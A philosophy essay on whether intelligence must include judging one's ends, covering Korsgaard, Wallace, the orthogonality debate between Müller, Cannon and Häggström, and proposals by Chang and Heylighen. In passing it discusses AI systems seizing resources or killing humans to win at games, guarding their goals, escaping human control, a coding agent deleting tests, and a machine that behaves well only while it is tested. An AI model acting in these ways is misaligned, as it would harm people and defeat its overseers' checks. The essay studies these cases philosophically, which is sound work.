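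Having good ends is also different from judging ends. A child can learn to be helpful and trustworthy long before she can ask whether she should be, and an obedient child takes many of her ends from her elders. Jukes, Mgonda and colleagues interviewed 95 parents and 27 teachers in Mtwara, Tanzania, in 2017, and found that they highly valued obedience and other aspects of social responsibility. When parents and teachers then rated 477 children, obedience accounted for more of the variation in the parents' ratings than any other factor. The study examined which abilities people value, not what they call intelligence, but it helps explain what "social responsibility" can involve.

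If the sand counter's owner has told it to dig, the fixed counter is the obedient one. It is still not socially responsible in a wider sense, because it ruins the residents' lives, but a built-in goal of helping people would be enough to meet that standard. Yoruba descriptions of intelligence in Nigeria, which emphasize listening deeply and seeing every side of an issue in context, come closer to reflection. Even these don't clearly require someone who sees every side to change her aims.

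### Who has to meet the standard

In 1956 the philosopher Peter Geach pointed out that "good" works differently from "red". A red car is a car and it is red, but "good car" can't be split up this way, because what makes a car good depends on the standard for cars. The standard for knives is roughly that they cut well. A knife can meet it perfectly even if nobody has any reason to want the knife, or if the only person who wants it is planning a murder. It can also meet the standard without responding to any reasons itself.

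The same is true of tests of intelligence, and of definitions that mention value explicitly, such as Gardner's and Stoddard's. A tester may choose tasks because she cares about justice, but a machine may do well on them as a means to an unrelated goal, such as counting grains of sand.

Geach thought that human action was a special case. People can do without knives, but they can't avoid choosing how to act, so calling a way of acting good is bound to guide them. One could similarly say that nobody who thinks can be wholly indifferent to whether she thinks well, so a standard for thinking applies to the thinker in a way that a standard for knives doesn't apply to a knife. This leaves open whether the standard for thinking well covers the thinker's ends.

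The examples in *Making Intelligence* show that thick concepts can differ on this point. An oak tree can be healthy without valuing its health or anything else, but an open-minded person has to respond to evidence herself. She wouldn't be open-minded if someone else changed her beliefs for her whenever the evidence changed. Intelligence is like open-mindedness in this respect, since it usually involves responding to evidence, and the fixed counter does that very well. We would need an argument about intelligence itself to show that it also requires responding to reasons about ends, because the word "intelligent" can express approval whether or not it does.

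Everyday usage suggests that the approval expressed by calling someone intelligent can be quite narrow. People who speak of a brilliant swindler praise his planning without implying that swindling is worthwhile. They likewise call a bank robber brave, although some philosophers would say that taking risks for a worthless end isn't true courage. Someone could say the same of the swindler's intelligence, but would then have to explain why ordinary speakers find "brilliant swindler" so natural.

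In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues use the name "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has, and they attribute this view to Russell, to Legg and Hutter, and to Bostrom. They argue that adopting it is itself a choice based on values, because one could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. They ask whether people want completely subservient machines or machines that can disagree with their designers about final goals.

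Blili-Hamelin and colleagues give a good reason to notice what the usual definitions leave out, but a weaker reason to change them. Someone who wants safe cars should ask for good brakes, but doesn't need to redefine speed to include braking. Russell, for example, kept the instrumental definition and urged engineers to build a different kind of machine. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also treat the instrumentality thesis as another name for Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, although the definition alone doesn't establish that thesis.

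A deeper objection is that one can't separate the description in a thick concept from the evaluation. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't understand why a community admired certain acts couldn't predict which new acts its members would call courageous. The acts might have nothing in common that the outsider could describe in neutral terms. If intelligence is like this, no neutral list of abilities will capture it, and a formula such as Legg and Hutter's will give wrong results in cases they didn't foresee. Critics reply that a description can be vague, or hard to put into words, without containing an evaluation. They add that people often use thick terms without approving, as when someone calls a friend too brave for his own good.

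If McDowell is right, anyone who recognizes intelligence has to understand certain values, but it doesn't follow that an intelligent system has to. Similarly, mathematicians may need good taste to see that a proof is elegant, even though the proof itself has no taste. McDowell's argument would bear more directly on the sand counters if people recognized intelligence, as they do kindness, partly by seeing that someone cares about the right things. Sternberg's respondents seem to have recognized wisdom in roughly that way, but intelligence much less so.

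### Replacing the ordinary concept

A scientist can accept that the ordinary concept of intelligence is full of values and decide to use a different concept. Carnap called this kind of replacement explication. Anna Alexandrova and Mark Fabian describe turning thick concepts into technical terms as a common strategy in the social sciences. Recommending *g* in place of intelligence is an example.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, are unusually open about doing this. They present their definition as a stipulation and admit that the label "true intelligence" is evaluative, because it implies that other systems' intelligence is false. But they claim that their five architectural conditions are not evaluative. For example, one can test whether a system revises a single body of knowledge without retraining, and the result doesn't depend on whether one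 approves. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues could reply that somebody still had to decide that these conditions matter. Both claims can be true, because choosing the conditions can involve a value judgment even if checking whether a system meets them does not.

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap that replacing a concept can change the subject. If someone asks whether more intelligent machines would be better at deciding what people should do, and she counts good sense as part of intelligence, a high score on Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't answer her question. A defender of explication can reply that she should ask two questions, one about the machine's ability to reach goals and one about its judgement. That reply works well as long as people keep asking both. English speakers can use "wisdom" for at least part of what the technical concept leaves out.

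In practice, the word "intelligence" often keeps its ordinary associations even when it is given a narrower definition. Sternberg and his co-author, in *Human Abilities*, call Boring's definition of intelligence as whatever the tests measure "empty and circular". Blili-Hamelin and colleagues read Boring as worrying that testers had set aside most of what the word suggests in favour of what they could measure. A reader who learns only that one machine is "more intelligent" than another may not know that the word has been narrowed in this way, and may trust both the machine's count of the grains of sand on a beach and its advice about whether to dig the beach up.

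Alexandrova and Fabian think that when research on a thick concept affects people's lives, those people should have a say in the values behind it. Giving them a say would make it harder to narrow the concept without anyone noticing, but it wouldn't guarantee a definition that includes judging ends, since the people of Boracay might be content with a narrow definition and a law against digging.

Narrowing the concept of intelligence can do harm, as Serpell's work in Zambia suggests. In the 1980s, most children in the Chewa community he studied failed to qualify for secondary school, and most of those who failed blamed their own lack of *nzelu*, the Chewa concept of intelligence, which includes social responsibility. Zambia's selection examinations test school learning but not social responsibility. A child who was among the most responsible in her village could therefore fail and conclude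 that she had little *nzelu*.

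## Arguments that intelligence must include judging ends

People can value good judgement about ends without counting it as part of intelligence, so including it in the definition requires an argument that intelligence would be incomplete or impossible without it. One such argument is that choosing means well already depends on judging ends. Another is that a machine with general intelligence should be able to think about whether its own goal is good, since it can think about everything else.

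### Korsgaard on taking the means

Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, but they disagree about whether it requires anything more. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) asks what gives even this requirement its authority. Her paper, first published in 1997, is about people, not machines.

1. A requirement can guide someone only if she could fail to meet it.
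2. Suppose that a person's end is simply whatever she most wants at the moment. If she doesn't take the means to something, she must have wanted something else more, so it wasn't her end. She can never fail.
3. Having an end must therefore involve more than a strong desire. She has to commit herself to it, so that it remains her end when she is tired, frightened or tempted.
4. To commit herself in this way, she has to regard the end as something she has reason to pursue. Otherwise she would have no answer to the next strong desire that came along.
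5. So the requirement to take the means applies only to someone who regards her end as worth pursuing.
6. She can regard ends as worth pursuing only if there are principles that direct her to adopt some ends. The requirement to take the means therefore depends on requirements about ends.

*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the instrumental principle "cannot stand alone". If that is right and being intelligent includes meeting the principle, Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill in instrumental reasoning leaves out something that the skill depends on.

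The argument is less convincing for machines than for people. Suppose the sand counter on Boracay sets out to finish the north beach by Friday but spends the week polishing shells. If its end is whatever moves it most, its end was polishing shells and nothing went wrong. But an engineer can open the program, find the stored goal, and trace the polishing to a fault. The machine has failed by the standard of its own goal, although it never regarded that goal as worth anything. Korsgaard could ask why the stored goal, and not the fault, counts as the machine's real end. If it counts because the designers meant to put it there, the standard comes from them, as in Russell's definition. The machine failed by that standard, but it doesn't follow that it had any reason to do better.

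Philosophers in Kant's tradition also use the instrumental principle, that one should take the means to one's ends, to defend other requirements of reason. As Finlay (2023) explains in *Against All Reason?*, they argue that a follower of Hume who accepts the principle as a requirement of reason itself has admitted one requirement that doesn't come from desire, and then has less ground for refusing others. Korsgaard (2024) makes a similar point in *How We Can Be Free*. "You ought to exercise" applies only to someone whose end is to be healthy, but the instrumental principle behind it applies to every rational being, whatever her ends are. It is as unconditional as Kant's categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles they can will as universal laws. Korsgaard thinks that conforming to both is part of what it is to act at all.

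This comparison answers the objection that no requirement could apply to people regardless of what they want, but it doesn't show that any such requirements about ends exist. A follower of Hume can also respond by giving up the instrumental principle. Finlay is sceptical of that principle, and on the Humean view he describes, reason only works out how to get what one desires.

Korsgaard's claim about action also makes it hard to explain how anyone can act badly. If conforming to the moral law is part of acting, someone who breaks it seems not to be acting. Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, proposes to solve this by separating two roles of the categorical imperative, which helps to constitute the practice of morality and also regulates what people do. An autonomous agent can break it in the regulating role. On this account, the fixed counter,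 which keeps digging after it learns how the digging harms the residents, could be an agent that acts badly, while on the stricter view it might not be an agent. Either way, it would still outwit the residents and dig up their beaches, and people would still need a word for that ability.

### Clever pursuit of bad ends

The most disputed step in Korsgaard's argument is that committing oneself to an end means regarding it as worth pursuing. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, denies this because people often choose what they consider a bad idea. A teacher may go to the beach on the first warm day of the summer term although he has a class to teach. The beach attracts him, and the thought that it would be good to go crosses his mind, but he doesn't accept that its pleasures are a reason to miss the class. Someone who is angry or embittered may even choose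 an action because it is bad.

Korsgaard replies that unless choosing involves accepting some general principle, nothing distinguishes a person's own choices from the psychological forces acting on her. Wallace agrees that people must be able to fail to carry out their choices, and that this may require the plans they choose to be somewhat general. But the teacher can have a plan, and fail to carry it out by missing the bus, without ever having thought the plan was good.

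People can also be very good at acting against their own judgement. Wallace cites many people's talent for putting off tasks that they consider worthwhile but difficult. He calls this "cleverness", a word he borrows loosely from translations of Aristotle, and thinks it plausible to count it as a form of instrumental rationality. He agrees with Korsgaard that merely wanting something doesn't require anyone to take the means to it. In his view the requirement comes from decisions, which are neither beliefs nor desires, and applies whether or not the person endorses what she has decided to do.

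Cleverness in Wallace's sense is close to what Bostrom means by intelligence, and it is compatible with a low opinion of one's own ends. If people can be clever in this way, then being good at achieving an end doesn't require thinking the end is good, let alone being right about it.

Even if Wallace is wrong, regarding an end as worthwhile is different from judging it correctly. The fixed counter might be fully convinced that nothing matters more than an accurate count of the sand. It would then meet Korsgaard's condition better than a person with doubts about her career. To fault the counter, Korsgaard needs the last step of her argument and must also show that the principles about ends rule out counting sand at the residents' expense. That requires a full moral theory, which she has, but its conclusions are about what rational agents must do, and she would need a further argument to connect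 them with intelligence.

### Coherence without worthwhile ends

Way (2012), in *Rationality, instrumental*, describes a problem for the view that people ought to take the means to their ends. Some ends are so wicked or crazy that people plainly ought not to take the means. An assassin who intends to kill a rival and believes he must buy poison to do it surely has no obligation to buy the poison.

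John Broome's solution depends on what "required" applies to. On the narrow reading, if someone intends an end and believes that a certain means is necessary, he is required to intend the means. On Broome's "wide-scope" reading, he is required to make the whole conditional true, that if he intends the end and believes the means necessary, he intends the means. The assassin breaks this requirement if he keeps his intention and his belief but doesn't intend to buy the poison. He can comply by intending to buy it or by giving up the murder.

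The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* mentions that a person can also comply by no longer believing that the means is necessary. Critics object that the wide-scope reading treats these ways of complying as equally good, although it seems worse to abandon a well-supported belief just because it is inconvenient. A defender can reply that the assassin who talks himself out of the belief breaks a separate rule about evidence.

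The wide-scope requirement resembles the ban on contradictory beliefs. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, give the example of someone who believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has overcooked the eggs. Her beliefs contradict one another whether or not eggs are worth cooking. If the instrumental requirement is of this kind, a person can break it without regarding any end as worthwhile, and Korsgaard's argument fails at its first step. Both sand counters meet the requirement, because the fixed counter intends to dig and the revising counter has given up the end.

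This sort of coherence also falls well short of intelligence. As John Brunero notes, the usual requirement covers only means that a person believes to be necessary. A counter that could use either a mechanical sieve or a teaspoon is therefore coherent even if it picks the teaspoon.

Korsgaard can still ask why anyone should care about coherence, and some philosophers think there may be no good answer. In 2005 Joseph Raz argued that instrumental rationality is a myth, and Niko Kolodny raised wider doubts about whether people have any reason to be coherent. A simpler explanation of why people should usually take the means to their ends is that reasons for an end "transmit" to the means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Someone with a reason to be healthy therefore has a reason to exercise. On this view, a worthless end provides no reason to take the means, so a sand counter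 with a worthless goal has no reason to dig, however firmly it intends to finish the count.

Korsgaard would accept that a worthless end gives nobody a real obligation to take the means to it. If her argument works, it proves that there is no requirement to take the means unless there are also required ends. She concludes that there are required ends, but a sceptic can accept the same proof and conclude instead that there is no requirement to take the means.

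A definition of intelligence doesn't need an "ought". A locksmith can rank burglars by how quickly they open a safe without supposing that any of them ought to open it. Legg and Hutter likewise measure how much reward an agent collects without saying that it ought to collect any. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, a defence of Kant's account of hypothetical imperatives, describes the question of how to achieve something as theoretical, because its answer depends on the facts. On the usual definitions, an intelligent system is good at answering such questions and acting on the answers. Korsgaard's argument is a problem only for a definition that adds an "ought". Russell's definition comes closest, since it sets a standard for what a limited machine ought to compute, but the designer, rather than the machine, can be responsible for meeting that standard.

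Some people think that achieving ends is not enough for intelligence. Guan's student thesis, *Is AI intelligent because of its instrumental rationality?*, gives the examples of a pupil who solves a mathematics problem by blindly following a procedure and a homeowner who gets rich when prices in his neighbourhood happen to rise. Both succeed without showing intelligence. But the pupil lacks an understanding of the method and the homeowner lacks foresight, and neither failing concerns whether the answer or the money was worth having. Guan proposes that intelligence comes from a network of motivations and the ability to adapt. Like Wang's definition, this gives goals a larger role, but goals can adapt for the worse.

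### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The argument from generality came out of a dispute about danger. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard case for thinking that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
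- Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them, which makes the argument invalid. The premise about control uses what they call general intelligence, in which a superintelligence is like a human mind but much better. They quote Bostrom's 2014 description of an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". The other premise, the orthogonality thesis, uses what they call instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching whatever goal one has. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't fix the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then be true only of the instrumental part.

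To repair the argument, someone has to use one meaning throughout. Müller and Cannon first try general intelligence. Human beings can reflect on their goals, so a mind that far exceeds theirs should be able to as well. A person who had grown up wanting only to count sand could come to see that as a poor way to spend a life. They consider what might stop a superintelligent machine from doing the same, and find four possibilities:

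1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to reflect on them, but wouldn't.
3. It would reflect on them, but never revise them.
4. It would reflect on its goals and revise them, but still not act on the revised ones.

They reject all four on the ground that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Müller and Cannon then consider instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaZero already play board games far better than any human, but they pose no threat because they have no information about anything outside the game. In a scenario from Stephen Omohundro, a chess computer becomes dangerous when it works out that more computing power, a secure electricity supply or the absence of human opponents would help it win more often. It is then reasoning outside the "frame" of the chessboard, which Müller and Cannon regard as a mark of general intelligence.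 They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

Müller and Cannon also imagine a vastly improved Go program. According to the standard argument, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning". It apparently could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary. They ask why a machine that can discover that its power supply is relevant would not also discover that reflecting on its goals is relevant.

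### Häggström's defence

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, and he thinks it makes sense to treat all intelligence as instrumental until someone finds a clear counterexample.

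He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, since by definition it can do whatever people can. He also rules out a machine that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones, because he uses "goal" to mean whatever a machine acts towards. He leaves open how often a machine would reflect on its final goal, which might depend on its design.

He mainly defends the remaining possibility, that the machine would reflect and keep its goal. He asks the reader to imagine being a machine that maximizes paperclip production and has begun to wonder whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, it needs a criterion for which goal is better. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to. Keeping its current goal would almost always lead to more, so it does not change it. Bostrom and Omohundro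 had given the same reason for expecting machines to protect their final goals.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and gives it an ultimatum. If it refuses to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If it agrees, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer compares the two outcomes, sees that obeying leads to more paperclips, and rewrites its own goal. (Häggström notes that this works on the two classical theories of rational decision, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial rival that aims partly to protect agents against this kind of blackmail.)

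The ultimatum shows that Häggström's picture does not require an unchanging final goal, but it does not support the view that intelligence includes judging ends. The maximizer gives up its paperclip goal because doing so will lead to more paperclips, and it would have adopted the goal of destroying ecosystems if offered the same terms.

Häggström also addresses which thoughts the Go program can have. A claim is accessible to a machine in the weak sense if the machine can consider whether it is true, and in the strong sense if the machine can also come to accept it. The program can certainly consider whether killing all humans would be bad. Whether it can accept that claim depends on whether the claim is true, since a more intelligent machine should be *less* able to accept falsehoods such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone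 isn't bad when it doesn't change the number of wins. Häggström therefore suggests that the program may reject the claim because it is intelligent. He adds that people who keep changing their aims may only be confused about what they want, and that the closest human match for the machine's dedication is perhaps a drug addict who robs his mother.

### What each side takes for granted

Häggström's defence partly assumes what is in dispute, because it treats the machine's present goal as the only possible criterion for comparing goals. A woman wondering whether to leave her career doesn't usually ask which choice would do most for the career. Häggström could reply that she must be consulting another of her goals, such as happiness. Perhaps she is, but if he insists that everyone always does this, he denies that there are reasons about ends of the kind Parfit believed in.

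The assumption is clearest in Häggström's answer to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a brilliant paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that the goal of such a machine would never have been to maximize paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. By the same reasoning, the revising counter's goal was to count sand until it learned of a good enough reason to stop. One can describe it that way, but doing so makes the whole ability to judge ends part of the goal, because the counter has to decide which reasons are good enough. Müller and Cannon can then ask whether a general intelligence needs a goal of that form.

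Häggström admits that his answer to Lindenfors has "a bit of circularity to it", because it presupposes that stable final goals such as making paperclips are possible. His defence would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent who learned them had to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical about it but gives it a probability above zero, and concludes only that some existential risk remains. Even if the Tall Order were true, humans might not be safe. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, for example, a machine that obeyed it might convert human beings into something that produced pleasure more efficiently.

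Part of his defence does not depend on what "bad" means. Suppose "bad" means "increases the world's suffering". The Go program can then agree that killing everyone would be bad and still do it, because its goals concern Go and not suffering. To show that such a machine is impossible, someone has to argue that understanding the suffering would motivate the machine to avoid causing it.

Müller and Cannon say that a general intelligence could reflect on its goals and "possibly revise them", and they take the orthogonality thesis to deny any connection between intelligence and the ability to reflect. But Bostrom's thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it allows an agent to reflect for a thousand years and keep its goal. People sometimes give up bad goals, which shows that minds like ours can do so, but they also sometimes think carefully for a long time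 and end up with worse ones. The ability to reflect would refute the orthogonality thesis only if reflection always changed certain goals once an agent was intelligent enough.

The general's retreat doesn't supply this either, since she gives up the battle to win the war, and nothing in the example makes her ask whether the war is worth winning. Müller and Cannon also mention an adult who lets a child win at chess. He looks beyond the game, but to something he already cares about, their shared enjoyment of it. So the line Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a principle behind it. The Go program will take electricity into account because electricity affects whether it wins, and it will take promises into account to the extent that they affect whether it wins.

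Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, and say that anyone who relies on this possibility no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. But such a machine seems to illustrate the thesis. If it knew it ought to stop counting sand and wasn't moved by this, it would combine high intelligence with a bad goal. Müller and Cannon also ask whether a superintelligence with no motivation at all would be dangerous, but a machine can lack moral motivation and still be strongly motivated to count sand.

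If everyone agreed to reserve "general intelligence" for systems that judge their ends, the fixed counter would no longer qualify, but it would keep all its abilities. Someone worried about it could drop the word and ask whether a machine that learns, predicts and plans that well could escape human control. Both counters have the broad understanding of the world that escape would require. A machine confined to a chessboard doesn't, and Müller and Cannon are right that it couldn't escape. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage, perhaps a catastrophe.

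### Wisdom and evolved values

In *Architectural Wisdom*, Chang (2026) keeps the instrumental definition of intelligence as optimizing for a given goal, and uses "wisdom" for judging whether anyone should optimize for that goal. Chang wants engineers to build wisdom as a separate layer that checks a plan before the system acts. The layer must make explicit the plan's time horizon, whose interests it counts and which losses would be irreversible.

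His examples are less clearly about ends than his definition is. A man with back pain takes painkillers and ignores the underlying injury until he can't be healed. He presumably wanted a healthy back all along, so he chose bad means. A coding agent told to clean up a set of files deletes the tests that show whether the software works. Its owner never wanted that, so the agent misunderstood its goal. Better planning would have helped the man, and better inference the agent, without either having to reject health or tidy files as a goal.

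Chang considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would already be wise. One of his answers is that this would make the orthogonality thesis false, when he holds that it is true. That answer assumes the thesis, which Müller and Cannon doubt for general intelligence. His other main answer is better. As long as a system's objective stays fixed, he argues, optimizing harder gives it no authority to question that objective. He concludes that engineers have to install wisdom, and that people should be able to revise the values in it. The system could then refuse bad goals, but its designers and overseers would decide which goals are bad.

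Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that values and intelligence can't be neatly separated. Evolution has given animals many built-in preferences that stand in for natural selection. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Such preferences also determine what the animal notices, and Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs something similar. Chess, with about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns in a game, has about 30⁶⁰, or 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences of moves. Outside a game, the possibilities are unlimited. A machine that had only one overriding goal, and had to work out how everything might affect that goal, would never act.

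Heylighen argues that language models avoid this problem because they learned what is relevant from human writing and absorbed human values along with it. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible would suggest human flesh as a raw material. That is too confident, since human writing also includes crime novels and war plans, which a different request could draw on. His claim is also about what training does to language models, not what intelligence requires.

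Heylighen's argument about relevance applies more widely, but it supports a need for values only in a very thin sense. He defines values as systematic preferences, and a preference for dry sand over wet is one of those. The sand counter needs thousands of such preferences to work, and it could learn all of them from experience of what helps it count. AlphaZero plays only to win, and it can do so without examining every sequence of moves. Heylighen doubts that shortcuts of this kind carry over from games to the open world. If he is right, it follows only that an intelligent machine needs many values, which ruthless and greedy people also have.

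### A standard for better and worse ends

None of these arguments shows that intelligence must include judging ends, but someone could choose to define it that way. To pass the paired-systems test, the definition would have to give the fixed counter a lower score for ignoring a good reason to stop, without rewarding a pliable machine that stops for any reason. One could give each machine ten good reasons to abandon its goal and ten bad ones, then score it by the share of good reasons that stop it minus the share of bad ones that do.

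| Machine | Good reasons that stop it | Bad reasons that stop it | Sensitivity to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed counter | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| Pliable counter | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 |
| Revising counter | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.8 |

The evaluator would have to combine this number with a measure of learning and planning. Multiplying the two would give the fixed counter zero, the same score as a stone. Adding them would let a good enough planner score well however indifferent it was to reasons. The machine also must not know about the test, because a fixed counter that knew could stop when given the good reasons and resume digging afterwards.

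Sorting the reasons into good and bad is harder, because it requires a standard for better and worse ends. Three possible standards from the discussion so far are coherence, informed desire and objective reasons.

**Coherence.** By this standard, a reason against an end is good if the end conflicts with the system's other ends or with its beliefs. Evaluators could check this without taking sides in moral philosophy, and NARS, Wang's reasoning system, already weighs its goals against one another. But the fixed counter has only one final goal, so that goal has nothing to conflict with and the counter gets a perfect score. A machine that has goals concerning both sand and people is more likely to have conflicts, and it could improve its score by dropping its goals concerning people.

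**Informed desire.** Here a good reason is one that would change what the system wanted if it knew all the relevant facts and thought about them carefully. This standard can count against many more ends than coherence can, because people often want things they would not want if they understood them better. But the fixed counter already knows the facts about the residents. If it would still want to dig just as much after further thought, then by this standard it has no reason to stop. Its rating would be lower only if fully informed agents would all want the same things, as Smith earlier held.

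Häggström, using a suggestion from Armstrong, describes a system's changing goals as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where these paths could end. If the orthogonality thesis is true, they could end almost anywhere, and if the Tall Order is true, they all end at the same point. They might instead end at one of a moderate number of points. In that case, two machines could both reflect perfectly and finish with opposite goals, and they would rate equally by the standard of informed desire.

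An evaluator could instead ask what well-informed *people* would want the machine to do. The fixed counter would then do badly, but the evaluator would have to decide which people count and what careful thought involves. Hypnosis changes what people want, just as careful thought can. To exclude hypnosis, the evaluator needs to know which changes of mind are improvements, and that is much of what the standard was supposed to explain.

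**Objective reasons.** If the residents' suffering is a reason not to dig, regardless of what the machine wants, the fixed counter either misses a good reason or sees it and isn't moved by it. Of these standards, only this one gives grounds for faulting the counter that don't depend on anyone's desires. It requires that such reasons exist, which Hume, Williams and many others deny, and that evaluators can find out what they are.

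A definition of intelligence can include judging ends without relying on all of Häggström's Tall Order. Häggström needs the claim that moral knowledge always moves an intelligent agent because he is asking what a superintelligent machine would do. A definition can make being moved by good reasons a condition of intelligence, even if many capable machines fail to meet it. But that gives us no reason to expect a capable machine to behave well, only a reason not to call it intelligent if it behaves badly.

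| Standard | Does the fixed counter lose credit for digging? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | No | Rewards having fewer concerns |
| Informed desire | Only if its own desires would change, or if other people's count | Needs an account of good reflection, and of whose desires matter |
| Objective reasons | Yes | Needs moral truths that evaluators can identify |

The standard of objective reasons also limits what anyone could learn from the test. Evaluators would have to use their own views about which reasons are good, and those views could be badly wrong, as many people's views about slavery once were. If a machine saw that its evaluators were making a mistake that serious and refused to go along with it, they would record that it had stopped for a bad reason and lower its score.
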